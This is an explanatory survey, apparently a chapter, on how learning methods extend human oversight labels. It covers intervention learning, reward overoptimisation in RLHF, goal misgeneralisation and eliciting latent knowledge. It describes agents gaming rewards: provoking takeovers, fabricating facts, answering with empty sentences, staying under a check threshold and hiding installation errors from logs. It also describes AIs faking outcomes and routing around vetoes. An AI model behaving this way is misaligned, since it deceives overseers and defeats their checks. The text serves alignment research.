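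Steering left stops being the better action once the car is alongside the lorry, because it may then take the car into oncoming traffic, while driving straight on is safe. A developer could find out when the preference reverses by pausing the simulator in predicted states and asking the supervisor which of the two actions she prefers. The developer could then set a longer horizon for an open road than for a junction, instead of using one value for the whole task.

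Training on comparisons alone was almost useless. The comparison loss depends only on the ratio between two actions' probabilities, so a policy can achieve a low loss while nearly always taking a third action that nobody has judged. Adding demonstrations prevents this. The choice of loss also mattered. When Cai and colleagues trained on the same kind of comparisons with two other published losses, the success rate fell to 35% and 32%, below the result without extrapolation, while a third loss reached 80%. Even correct extrapolated labels can therefore make a policy worse if the training method uses them badly.

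### Spreading values backwards

Proxy Value Propagation works in the opposite direction. It extends human labels to states that the agent visited earlier, so it doesn't need a prediction model. The method learns a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. When the supervisor takes over, it pushes the value of her action towards +1 and the value of the action she rejected towards −1. For every recorded step, including those where she did nothing, it also pushes the value towards

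Q(s, a) = γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the state that followed and the maximum is over all actions a′ in that state. If γ is 0.9, an action that leads to a state with a +1 action gets a value of 0.9, and the action before that gets 0.81. The agent then chooses the actions with the highest values.

With human supervisors, cars trained in this way reached their destination in 86% of test drives after 40,000 steps. In a single run without the backward spreading, they reached it in 22%. Peng and colleagues conclude that passing information from the judged states to the others is critical. Cai and colleagues reported 46% for the method after only a quarter as much training, so some of its disadvantage may be due to slower learning.

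Because the formula takes the maximum, it readily passes the +1 back to earlier steps, but usually not the −1. Suppose the car drives towards the lorry for three steps before the supervisor steers away. The best action in the state where she intervenes is hers, with a value of 1, so the step that brought the car there gets 0.9. The formula therefore values driving into a situation that requires a rescue almost as highly as the rescue. Only the last action, the one she rejected, gets a low value.

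Peng and colleagues describe a more extreme version of this problem from preliminary experiments in which they gave the agent a reward of +1 for every step on which the human was driving. They report that the agent can maximise its reward by constantly behaving badly so that the human always takes control. Proxy Value Propagation limits the problem by setting the value of a human action to 1, so the benefits of a long takeover don't accumulate.

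### Labels that can't change back

Applying a label to earlier or later states is much safer if the label can change only once. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studies robots that can get irreversibly stuck, for instance by pushing an object off a table. Without help, a stuck robot stays stuck, so a "stuck" label also holds for every later state, and a "free" label for every earlier one.

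The paper's algorithm, PAINT, uses this to label a whole recording with a few questions. The first question is about the middle state. If the robot was already stuck there, it got stuck in the first half. Otherwise, it got stuck in the second half or not at all. The next question is about the middle of that half, and so on. A recording of 500 states takes about nine questions. In a simulated maze with trenches that the agent could enter but not leave, PAINT labelled all 200,000 visited states with about 3,260 questions, or one for every 61 states.

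Every label is correct if the person's answers are correct and being stuck is permanent, without any assumption about similarity or smoothness. But a single wrong answer can cause many wrong labels. Suppose a robot gets stuck at state 400 of 500, and a person looking at state 250 mistakenly says it is already stuck. The search then skips every state after 250, and about 150 states get the wrong label.

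Few oversight labels satisfy the condition. A car that is in danger now may be safe two seconds later, and a supervisor who forbids overtaking before a bend may allow it afterwards. But a developer could use the same search for questions whose answers can't change back, such as whether an agent has deleted the only copy of a file or sent a confidential message.

PAINT also needs labels for states that the agent hasn't visited, and these labels are uncertain. It predicts them with a classifier trained on the labelled states, and uses the predictions to decide when to request help. In the maze, the classifier correctly marked the route to the goal as safe but marked everything else as stuck, including places from which the agent could have returned. Xie and colleagues point out that this was useful because it kept the agent from exploring irrelevant areas. It would be a problem if a later task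 required going through those areas.

Xie and colleagues also prove a limit on how much total reward the agent can lose through such errors. If the classifier's estimate is never off by more than δ, the loss is at most about 2δ · R / (1 − γ)², where R is the range of rewards for one step. If δ is 1%, R is 1 and γ is 0.99, this limit is 200, although an agent can't receive more than 100. The limit therefore gives no useful guarantee about unvisited states, even if the labels on 200,000 visited states are perfect.

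### Does an intervention concern the future or the past?

Predictive Preference Learning assumes that people intervene because of what is about to happen. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found a different pattern when eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. They trained a reference model to estimate V*(s), which shows how close each state is to success. When people took over, the robot's current action was about as good, relative to the best one available, as it was at other times. The difference was that V* had stopped rising, or had fallen, over the preceding steps. The researchers therefore model a person who is more likely to intervene when

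V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ

where k is the number of steps she looks back and δ is the least progress she will accept.

If people behave like this, part of their objection is to what happened in earlier states. Suppose a robot arm grips a peg at the wrong angle and pushes it against the edge of a hole for 20 steps before someone takes over. Applying the person's correction to the next four predicted states would teach the robot to stop pushing, but would leave the original mistake, the grip, unlabeled. To account for this kind of delay, the driver-assistance system that Schwager and colleagues built extends each pedal intervention backwards by up to three seconds.

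The evidence for the pattern is suggestive but limited. On new data, 17.5% of the interventions that the progress model predicted happened, and the model predicted 61% of the interventions that happened. A model based on the quality of the robot's current action did worse, with 11% and 45%, and random guessing achieved 8% on both. The experiment may also have encouraged the pattern, since the participants' task was to intervene when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. A person can also wait before correcting a robot arm that is stuck on a table, but has to act immediately when a car is about to crash. The students who trained cars for Cai and colleagues saw the predicted path and were told to intervene only if it looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. What an intervention refers to therefore probably depends on the task, the display and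 the instructions, and a developer should establish this before extending labels in either direction.

Another finding is more troubling for Predictive Preference Learning because it concerns the present state. On average, the actions people took during interventions would have taken about 3.2 times as long to reach success as the best action, compared with 1.9 times for full demonstrations. In 30% of the interventions, the robot ended up further from success than when the person took over. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. A comparison that always favours the human would then be wrong in 30% to 48% of cases, even before it is extrapolated to predicted states.

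These figures may be too pessimistic, because the reference model has its own way of doing each task. Someone who grasps an object from the left may get a low score from a model that would grasp it from the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues say such differences are the likely reason people and trained policies often preferred different actions.

Their results also suggest caution about the earlier ablation, because its supervisor was simulated. They compared six learning methods under several simulated supervisors, and the ranking of the methods changed with the supervisor. Only one of these supervisors, the progress model, reproduced the ranking they had obtained with real people. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, the simulated supervisor was a neural network that took over whenever the predicted path contained a crash or the car was too slow, and its corrections were usually good.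 The 76% success rate shows that the complete method works with real drivers, but the gap between 81% for comparisons and 36% for targets might differ with them.

Teegavarapu and colleagues use interventions more cautiously. Their algorithm gives a small bonus to the human's actions to encourage the robot to explore them, but prevents the bonus from spreading backwards by keeping two sets of values. The first is learned only from the reward for completing the task. The second also includes the bonus for the current step, but uses the first set to estimate everything after that step. With a single set of values, the bonus spread to all the visited states of a simple grid world, and the agent got stuck before it reached the goal. On two tasks with a real two-armed robot, putting a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack and pouring coffee beans into a beaker, the full algorithm succeeded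 in 50% and 70% of attempts. A method that combined imitation with ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in 0% and 30%.

This seems to contradict Peng and colleagues, who found that backward spreading was essential. But the robots in these experiments received a reward when they completed the task, and could learn from it which earlier states lead to success. The cars trained by Proxy Value Propagation had no reward and could learn this only from human labels. When labels are the only source of this information, spreading them backwards may be worth the errors it causes.

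### What does it mean when nobody intervenes?

Supervisors don't intervene during most of a training run, so a rule for interpreting the steps where they do nothing can produce far more labels than the interventions do. Peng and colleagues assume that the agent's behaviour matches the human's preferences whenever she doesn't intervene. If she waits 20 steps before rescuing a stalled robot, a method that counts not intervening as approval records 20 approvals of the stalling and only one takeover.

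Korkmaz and Bıyık use a more realistic model, in which silence also depends on the effort of intervening and on what the person expects the robot to do. They tested it with ten people who taught a real robot arm to put an octagonal block through a matching hole. The participants intervened 30% to 40% of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than both a rule that always predicts silence and a neural network trained on data from earlier rounds. But it uses only the current state, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see whether a robot fails in a way it can recover from. They also assume that people know what the robot will do.

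Even if a supervisor always intervenes promptly and correctly, we may learn almost nothing about the task from the times she doesn't intervene. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) show this in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* for a supervisor who has only an emergency stop. They measure how much the true reward can differ between the best and worst of the policies that minimize the expected number of stops. The difference is zero if she stops every action that differs from the best one, because only the best policy then minimizes stops. But almost any policy qualifies if she stops only one dangerous action in one state.

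In one simulation, the supervisor stopped a lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A method designed only to avoid these stops learned to keep the lander away from the ground. The supervisor had no reason to stop the lander, but it never landed.

Pronovost and colleagues also point out that an action can be unacceptable even if the supervisor never stops it, because it may lead to a state where a stop is unavoidable. For example, a supervisor may say nothing while a car accelerates on the straight before a sharp bend and object only once no action is safe, in which case her earlier silence was a poor label for the acceleration.

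Their remedy is to start from a policy that already contains some information about the task, such as one learned from demonstrations, and to penalise the agent both for departing from it and for being stopped. In the lander simulation, this raised the success rate from 62% to 99%. When the supervisor reacted 32 steps late, the combined method still succeeded 99% of the time, while the method that only avoided stops succeeded 1% of the time. When the supervisor missed 99% of the moments when she should have pressed the button, the combined method succeeded 95% of the time and the method that only avoided stops 20%.

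The starting policy has to contain information that the stops don't. A starting policy that had learned only from the stops had a success rate of nearly 50%, and further training barely changed it. All the supervisors were simulated, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with real people.

A supervisor's silence has a more precise meaning when she can see the car's predicted path. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, a supervisor who doesn't take over has just seen where the car would be at each of the next ten steps and has let it continue. But the car chooses a new action at every step, so it might follow the path she accepted for three steps and then turn. A developer who wants to use her silence as a label could compare the predicted and actual routes afterwards and keep the label only for the steps where they agree.

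## What happens when the agent is optimised against extrapolated labels?

Most of the theory so far assumes a fixed source of states, but an agent's actions determine which states it reaches. If training rewards the agent according to extrapolated labels, it learns to seek the states and actions with the highest labels. Some of these are good, but others have labels that are too high, and the training signal doesn't distinguish the two. An error that affects one recorded state in a hundred can therefore come to affect most of what the agent does.

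Researchers have studied this problem mainly in language models, where the state is a user's question and the action is an answer. A reward model extrapolates human labels by scoring answers that nobody has judged, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model to get high scores.

### How a rare error takes over

Developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from a reference policy, which is normally the same model before RLHF. The policy that best trades the learned reward r against this penalty has a simple form, which Zhao (2026) derives in *From Approximation to Emergence*:

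π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp( r(s, a) / β ) / Z(s)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β gives the reward more influence over the policy.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference policy gives them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The learned reward is 60% true quality and 40% some irrelevant feature. Suppose that only the worst answer has this feature, perhaps a very confident tone. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the formula gives these results:

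| Penalty β | Share of the worst answer | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild optimisation helps, because the reward ranks the two common answers correctly. Stronger optimisation makes the policy worse than at the start, while the learned reward keeps rising. A test before training would have shown little sign of the problem, because the reward ranks the better answer higher in 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from the reference policy.

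### The coverage bound

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, limit how large the average error can become. Let e be the extrapolated label minus the true one, where both lie between 0 and 1. Let w be how many times as often a state and action occur under the new policy as in the labelled data. Averaging e over the new policy's behaviour is the same as averaging w · e over the labelled data, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality does the rest:

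|E_new[e]| = |E_train[w · e]|
≤ √E_train[w²] · √E_train[e²]

The first factor is the coverage coefficient, C, and the second is the root mean squared error on data like the labelled data. In the bound for predicted states, a mismatch between labelled and visited states added to the error, but here it multiplies the error.

Suppose that narrow gaps between parked cars make up 1% of the labelled states, and that a car in training comes to spend half its time in them. Then w is 50 in the gaps and about 0.505 elsewhere, so

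E_train[w²] = 0.01 · 50² + 0.99 · 0.505² ≈ 25.25

The coefficient is the square root of this, about 5.02. If the mean squared error is 0.01, its root is 0.1, and the average error under the new policy can reach about 0.50.

The inequality has no hidden constants and is nearly tight. For example, a label that is correct everywhere except in the gaps, where it approves every action a human would veto, has a mean squared error of exactly 0.01 and an average error of 0.5 under the new policy.

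If the labelled data contained gaps, w would be infinite there, and so would the bound. The true error can't exceed 1, so an infinite bound means only that the labelled data place no limit on the error in the gaps.

Better accuracy lowers the bound slowly, because the bound depends on the square root of the mean squared error. Moving labels to the states the agent visits is more effective. If the gaps made up 10% of the labelled states, the coefficient would be 1.67 and the bound 0.17. Without moving any labels, the developer would have to cut the mean squared error to a ninth to get the same bound. Tang and colleagues also show that the coefficient is at most the product of two factors, one for new situations and one for new behaviour. The developer needs labels from the new city if the car has moved to one, or labels on squeezing through gaps if the car has learned that manoeuvre.

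The bound is more useful for understanding failures than for certifying an agent. A developer can't calculate C before training, because it depends on the policy that training will produce. Tang and colleagues also note that developers can't normally calculate the squared error from comparisons between answers, because comparisons don't include the true scores.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

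Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the standard experiment in 2022. A large "gold" reward model stands in for the human, and a smaller reward model learns from its labels. When they trained a policy against the smaller model, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. This pattern, called overoptimisation, is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

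*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) found the same pattern when the reward came from a written list of criteria. During training, a cheap AI judge checked each answer against the list. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much graded answers to new questions. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but a constant bias would not explain these declines, because it would shift all of that judge's scores equally.

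Yang and colleagues then randomly removed some of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that the policy couldn't rely on any one of them. With about half removed, the average late score on science rose from 50.4% to 57.4%, but the score still fell by 16 points from its peak.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied what policies learn to exploit by training small language models against two reward models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama. Both reward models had learned from the same pool of comparisons, and each was right on 79.8% of new ones. After 600 steps, between 41% and 66% of the gain in learned reward was not matched by a gain in the gold score.

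The Qwen-based reward model gave higher scores to confident detail. Policies trained against it invented facts about nonexistent laws, novels and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before training. The Llama-based reward model gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent, and policies trained against it often explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. They left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. Few training questions had false premises or lacked an answer, so neither reward model could learn much about honest uncertainty from the labels.

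A reward for avoiding mistakes can fail in a different way, because an agent can earn it without attempting the task. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on competition mathematics, using reward models that score each step of a solution. With the reward model that looks for the first wrong step, the policy earned a perfect score within 100 training steps by answering every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mathematics and therefore no error. The lunar lander similarly avoided every emergency stop by never landing. With the other reward model, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. When the researchers rephrased the solutions without changing the mathematics, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and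 might have solved few of these problems under any reward, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the scores were unreliable than that training reduced the policy's ability.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training destroyed the model's ability to answer correctly. The reward came from an automatic checker that sometimes accepted wrong answers. Averaged over five runs, the checker's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Each run used only 320 sampled answers. This is an extreme case because 56% of the answers the checker accepted from the starting model were already wrong, so training only had to make such answers more common.

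According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimisation also occurs when developers train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, or simply generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one.

### Staying close to a reference policy

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the gold score stopped improving but hardly fell. They attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. An exploratory run with a weaker penalty supports this explanation, since its gold score fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 in two runs with stronger penalties.

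This remedy assumes that the reference policy already behaves acceptably and that the labels cover what it does. It also limits how much the agent can improve. If the reference policy almost never shows the best behaviour, a strong penalty rules that behaviour out along with the exploits.

The usual penalty is also a poor safeguard against rare disasters. It is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the labelled data came from the reference policy, this is the average of log w over the new policy's behaviour. In the example of the parked cars, the divergence is about 1.6. If a policy instead raises the frequency of one dangerous state from one in a million to one in a hundred, the divergence is only 0.08, although the agent enters that state 10,000 times as often. The coverage coefficient is about 10, twice its value for the parked cars, because it squares w, whereas the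 KL divergence takes the logarithm. The average label may still be accurate, since 99% of the agent's behaviour is unchanged, even if the remaining 1% is fatal.

### Pessimism where labels are scarce

A developer can also subtract a margin for uncertainty from each extrapolated label. Suppose the learned reward r̂ is always within u of the true reward r, where u is larger in unfamiliar states. A pessimistic agent maximises r̂ − u instead of r̂. If π is the policy it learns and π′ is any other policy, then

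E_π[r] ≥ E_π[r̂ − u] ≥ E_π′[r̂ − u] ≥ E_π′[r] − 2 · E_π′[u]

The first step holds because the true reward is never below r̂ − u, the second because π maximises that quantity, and the third because r̂ is at least r − u.

The agent therefore does at most 2u worse than any alternative, where u depends only on the uncertainty along the alternative's path. This means the labels only have to cover one good way of behaving, rather than every state the agent could reach. Tang and colleagues cite earlier guarantees for RLHF that also depend on how well the labels cover the target policy.

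For example, suppose the learned reward is 0.8 for staying on the road, with an uncertainty of 0.05, and 0.9 for a short cut across the pavement, with an uncertainty of 0.6. An ordinary agent takes the short cut because its reward is higher. A pessimistic agent subtracts the uncertainty from each reward, gets 0.75 for the road and 0.3 for the short cut, and stays on the road. If an unlabelled short cut is safe and legal, the pessimistic agent misses it.

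This method depends on how u is chosen. A developer who knows a Lipschitz constant could set u to that constant times the distance to the nearest state with an exact score. Developers rarely know such a constant for a reward model, so they often train an ensemble of reward models and use the lowest score. This assumes that wherever labels are scarce, at least one model in the ensemble does not overestimate the score.

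The evidence for ensembles is mixed. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the lower of the Qwen-based and Llama-based scores, the trained policy's answers beat the starting model's in 61.4% of comparisons judged by separate AI models, compared with 66.6% without the ensemble. Neither reward model could check facts, so taking the minimum couldn't correct that shared weakness. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports better results with the minimum, especially with larger reward models, while averaging the scores gave no significant gain over a single model. Its reward models each learned from a different round of labels, which may be why their errors overlapped less.

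### Reweighting old labels and collecting new ones

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that even unlimited labels on the old policy's answers don't solve the problem. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the best fit to those answers won't be the best fit to the new policy's answers. Their method periodically retrains the reward model on the old labels, giving more weight to comparisons between answers that the current policy is likely to produce. In their tests, it improved a summarisation model and a chatbot without new labels.

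Reweighting can't create information, though. With 1,000 labelled states in the parked-cars example, only ten would be in the gaps, and those ten would carry half the total weight. The estimate would be about as noisy as one from roughly 40 labels (1,000 / 25.25) collected under the new policy. The method also assumes that the old policy could have produced every answer the new one gives. Language models formally satisfy this assumption because they give every possible answer some probability. But Zhao points out that the probability of a whole answer can be extremely small, in which case the labelled data almost certainly contain nothing like it.

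A more direct remedy is to label what the new policy does. Wolf and colleagues tested this over four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labellers. In each round, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers, trained a new reward model and then trained the policy again. After one round, the gold score became negative once the policy reached a KL divergence of about 200 from the reference, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at that distance. Keeping the labels from every round worked best, but using only the latest ones also prevented the collapse, so the improvement didn't come only from having more labels. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

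Policies that had already overoptimised were hard to repair, even with a better reward model, and restarting from the reference policy in every round was the most reliable choice. An agent that acts in the world may not be able to start over if it has already done something irreversible.

Wang and colleagues tested a method that checks only a random sample of answers during training. A checked answer receives the gold score instead of the learned one, minus a penalty if the learned score was far too high. They varied how often they checked while keeping the expected penalty constant. Checking 20% of answers with a small penalty raised the win rate from 66.6% to 71.4%, whereas checking 2% with a penalty ten times as large raised it only to 67.2%. They attribute part of the difference to the rare, large penalties, which let a few answers dominate each training update.

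Checking only the answers on which two reward models strongly disagreed reached 73.1%, but was no more efficient per check than random checking. The policy may have learned to stay just below the threshold for a check, but the evidence for this is weak because the difference from random checking could be due to chance.

Fresh labels can correct new errors only if the person or model giving them can recognise those errors. Training on fresh human judgments still rewards an agent for finding whatever people judge too generously. *CARE* (2026) calls periodic human feedback the standard remedy but says it is slow and expensive, and suggests instead updating written criteria whenever the policy learns to exploit them.

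### When rewards hold up

Overoptimisation can be avoided at some levels of training. Wang and colleagues found that more labels made reward models much harder to exploit. In a milder test, they generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest learned reward. The share of the gain in learned reward that the gold score didn't support fell from 42% with 5,000 training comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

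What the reward measures also matters. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a reward that depended only on the format of answers to questions about charts. Training multiplied the reward by 4.7 but accuracy by only 1.1. When the reward also depended on the answer itself, accuracy improved more than four times as much per unit of reward.

*ViCo* (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart from its picture. The reward came from a structured comparison of discrete elements rather than a neural network's overall score. Training ran for 2,000 steps, twice as long as usual, and the reward rose together with the scores from a separate AI judge. The judge's score fell only slightly towards the end, from 3.6 to 3.5. A likely reason is that there are few ways to match a chart's elements without reproducing the chart. However, this reward involves much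 less extrapolation than a reward model does, because it checks the output against a known target. An overseer seldom has such a target.

Even a flawed reward can be useful if training stops in time. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the policy improved for at least the first 200 steps, and its best score was about the same with and without their remedy. A developer who tracks scores from an independent judge can keep the version of the policy that scored highest, as long as the judge doesn't have the same errors as the reward.

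## What if the judged states fit more than one rule?

Optimisation exploits labels that are wrong, but extrapolation can also fail when every label is right and the model reproduces all of them. Suppose a warehouse robot moves canisters while a supervisor watches. She vetoes lifting canisters of acid and approves lifting canisters of water. The acid has always come in red canisters and the water in blue ones, so at least two rules fit all her judgments:

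| Canister | Supervisor's label | "Don't lift red ones" | "Don't lift dangerous ones" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, acid | veto | veto | veto |
| Blue, water | approve | approve | approve |
| Red, water | none | veto | approve |
| Blue, acid | none | approve | veto |

Such a learning problem is underspecified, which means that the data don't determine the rule. More labels of the same kind don't help, as Bayes' rule shows:

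P(colour rule | labels) / P(danger rule | labels) = [P(labels | colour rule) / P(labels | danger rule)] · [P(colour rule) / P(danger rule)]

Both rules predict every label, so the first ratio on the right is 1, and the learner's relative confidence in the two rules doesn't change. Testing on judged canisters held back from training doesn't reveal the problem either, because both rules score 100%. Random sampling might eventually turn up an exception, but if one canister in a thousand has the wrong colour, a random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of including none of them.

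### Colour or shape?

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created this ambiguity on purpose. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in computer-generated mazes, then tested it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was correct in every maze the agent had seen, but it would have been the same whether the goal was the colour or the shape.

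In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal. Langosco and colleagues consider this potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because the agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. The agent in the maze still navigated well, and a skilled robot following the colour rule would deliver blue canisters of acid efficiently.

### Selecting one policy out of twenty

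In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models in which such rival rules are easy to observe. They first trained a small model on two characters' sample answers to questions tagged A or B. "Alice" answered the A questions correctly and refused the B questions, while "Bob" did the opposite. The model learned to respond as each character about half the time.

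The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although the underlying questions were the same. The model now behaved like Alice. Training on B instead made it behave like Bob and ruined its performance on A.

In their explanation, the model behaves like a weighted mixture of policies,

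π(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x)

where x is the question, y the answer and wᵢ the weight of policy i. Training changes the weights and leaves the policies as they are. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of this process, the weight of every policy that earns less than the maximum reward shrinks to zero. If several policies tie for the maximum, the one with the largest initial weight grows fastest. This is worse than the Bayesian case, where the ratio between two tied rules stays constant. Here, training on labels that can't separate the rules makes the model increasingly committed to the one it already favoured.

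A larger experiment used six tags, A to F. Each policy answered questions with three of the tags and refused the rest, which gives 20 possible policies. The researchers rewarded correct answers on A, D and F. Only one policy answers all three, and its probability rose to nearly 1. Accuracy reached about 60% on A, D and F and fell to zero on B, C and E. If the researchers had rewarded only A and D, four policies would have fit the rewards equally well.

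Updating the model regularly may not solve the problem. In another version, the tags were years, and each policy answered questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions mostly selected the 2025 policy, and further training on 2026 questions selected the 2026 policy. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout.

That last result was inevitable because none of the three policies answered 2027 questions. The researchers describe their models as deliberately artificial, so the experiments show that training can cause such failures, but not how often. Other models have done well on unlabelled cases, as in the weak-to-strong experiments. But the failure doesn't depend entirely on artificial tags. When the researchers replaced A and B with two different sets of questions, training on either set still reduced accuracy on the other to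 zero.

### When the human judges appearances

A harder ambiguity arises because people can judge only what they see. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A learned model predicts what the vault's camera would show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system carries out the sequence that the second model scores highest. A sequence that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake would score very well.

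To predict the video correctly, the first model probably has to represent the fact that the diamond is gone. The researchers therefore propose adding a "reporter" that answers questions about what is really happening. They would train it on simple scenarios in which people are sure of the answers, but two very different reporters would fit this training data:

- The direct translator converts what the prediction model represents about the vault into human terms.
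- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

A rule that reports what is true and a rule that reports what a human would believe (the human simulator) agree wherever the human can see well, and differ when the camera footage is misleading. If people make mistakes in the training data, the human simulator fits that data better, because it reproduces those mistakes.

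Christiano and colleagues look for training data that would separate the two. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose she exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera, and an observer checks three others and notices nothing. A reporter that simulates this observer would get the label wrong, but one that simulates a more thorough human, who checks all hundred, would get it right. The second reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that no human understands.

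AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but the prediction model may have learned things that the assistants can't explain with reasonable resources. People could also adopt the most accurate model of the world that a computer search can find. In the worst case, that model has no concept of a diamond, so people couldn't use it to label anything. The researchers reject a method if they can describe one plausible case where it fails. Their argument therefore shows that none of these methods is guaranteed to work, but any of them might still work in practice.

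### How feedback on appearances rewards hiding errors

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what ordinary RLHF learns from a human who sees only part of what happens. When she sees the observations o, she thinks the agent's true trajectory is s with probability B(s | o). She therefore judges the average value

G_obs(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) · G(s)

where G(s) is the true value of the trajectory to her. The agent learns to maximise G_obs instead of G.

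In one of their examples, an agent installs software and a person reads the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the log empty, as if the agent hadn't tried. Suppose a success is worth 6, a reported failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and not trying 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. If the person thinks an empty log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure, she values it at 0.1 · (−6) = −0.6. The agent's options then compare as follows:

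| Policy | Value judged from the log | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Install and report errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 2.7 | 0 |
| Don't install | −0.6 | 0 |

RLHF would teach the agent to hide its errors. With these numbers, it would favor honest reporting only if she thinks there is more than an 83% chance that a failure occurred when the log is empty.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. In the opposite failure, overjustification, an agent wastes effort proving that it did well, for instance by filling the log with details the person would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best isn't the best, it must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the human.

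A developer who knows what the human believes can try to correct for it, but the feedback may still fit several value functions. Another function G′ produces exactly the same feedback as G if, for every observation o,

Σₛ B(s | o) · [G′(s) − G(s)] = c

where c is the same constant throughout. In the example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages. If the person considers both equally likely, her feedback reveals only the average of their values. Values of 6 and 6 fit as well as values of 0 for the honest success and 12 for the other, and an agent that learned the second pair would suppress errors.

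The researchers simulated four cases in which ordinary RLHF failed. Taking the human's beliefs into account produced the best policy in three of them. The researchers attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback still fitted several value functions. The simulation used the human's exact beliefs, which no developer would have. The researchers prove that when the feedback determines the values, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

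### What does a veto rule out?

A veto blocks one action but may leave a close variant open. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an imaginary AI meant to make people happy. It plans to give them heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for heroin. It then considers giving them cocaine, using a new drug that is on no list, and paying humans to administer heroin. Each plan makes the smallest change that avoids the latest penalty.

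Blocking a plan doesn't change why the agent preferred it. If 50 similar plans all score higher than the best acceptable one, the supervisor has to veto all 50, and the agent may think of more as it becomes more capable. According to Arbital, this problem is foreseeable under three conditions: the agent searches for whatever best meets some criterion, there are too many options to list, and nobody has specified exactly what is valuable. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, because a programmer can check every square. Arbital recommends letting agents choose from approved kinds of plan instead of allowing any plan that isn't forbidden.

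A commenter on the page named Paul agrees that such patches would fail but expects few sensible developers to build an AI that maximises an explicit goal with exceptions added. The page's author replies that agents trained on human approval would probably also end up searching for whatever scores highest. The policies that learned to exploit reward models support the author, since nobody had written down the goals they pursued, though they had far fewer options than the AI in the story.

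An agent could also learn the general rule behind the vetoes. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the example of a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. If its designers forbid only that, it may break a blue one next. After several such vetoes, it should infer that it mustn't break vases at all. The post's hope is that enough varied examples, such as "don't vacuum the cat", would let an AI infer quite different prohibitions, such as not imprisoning children.

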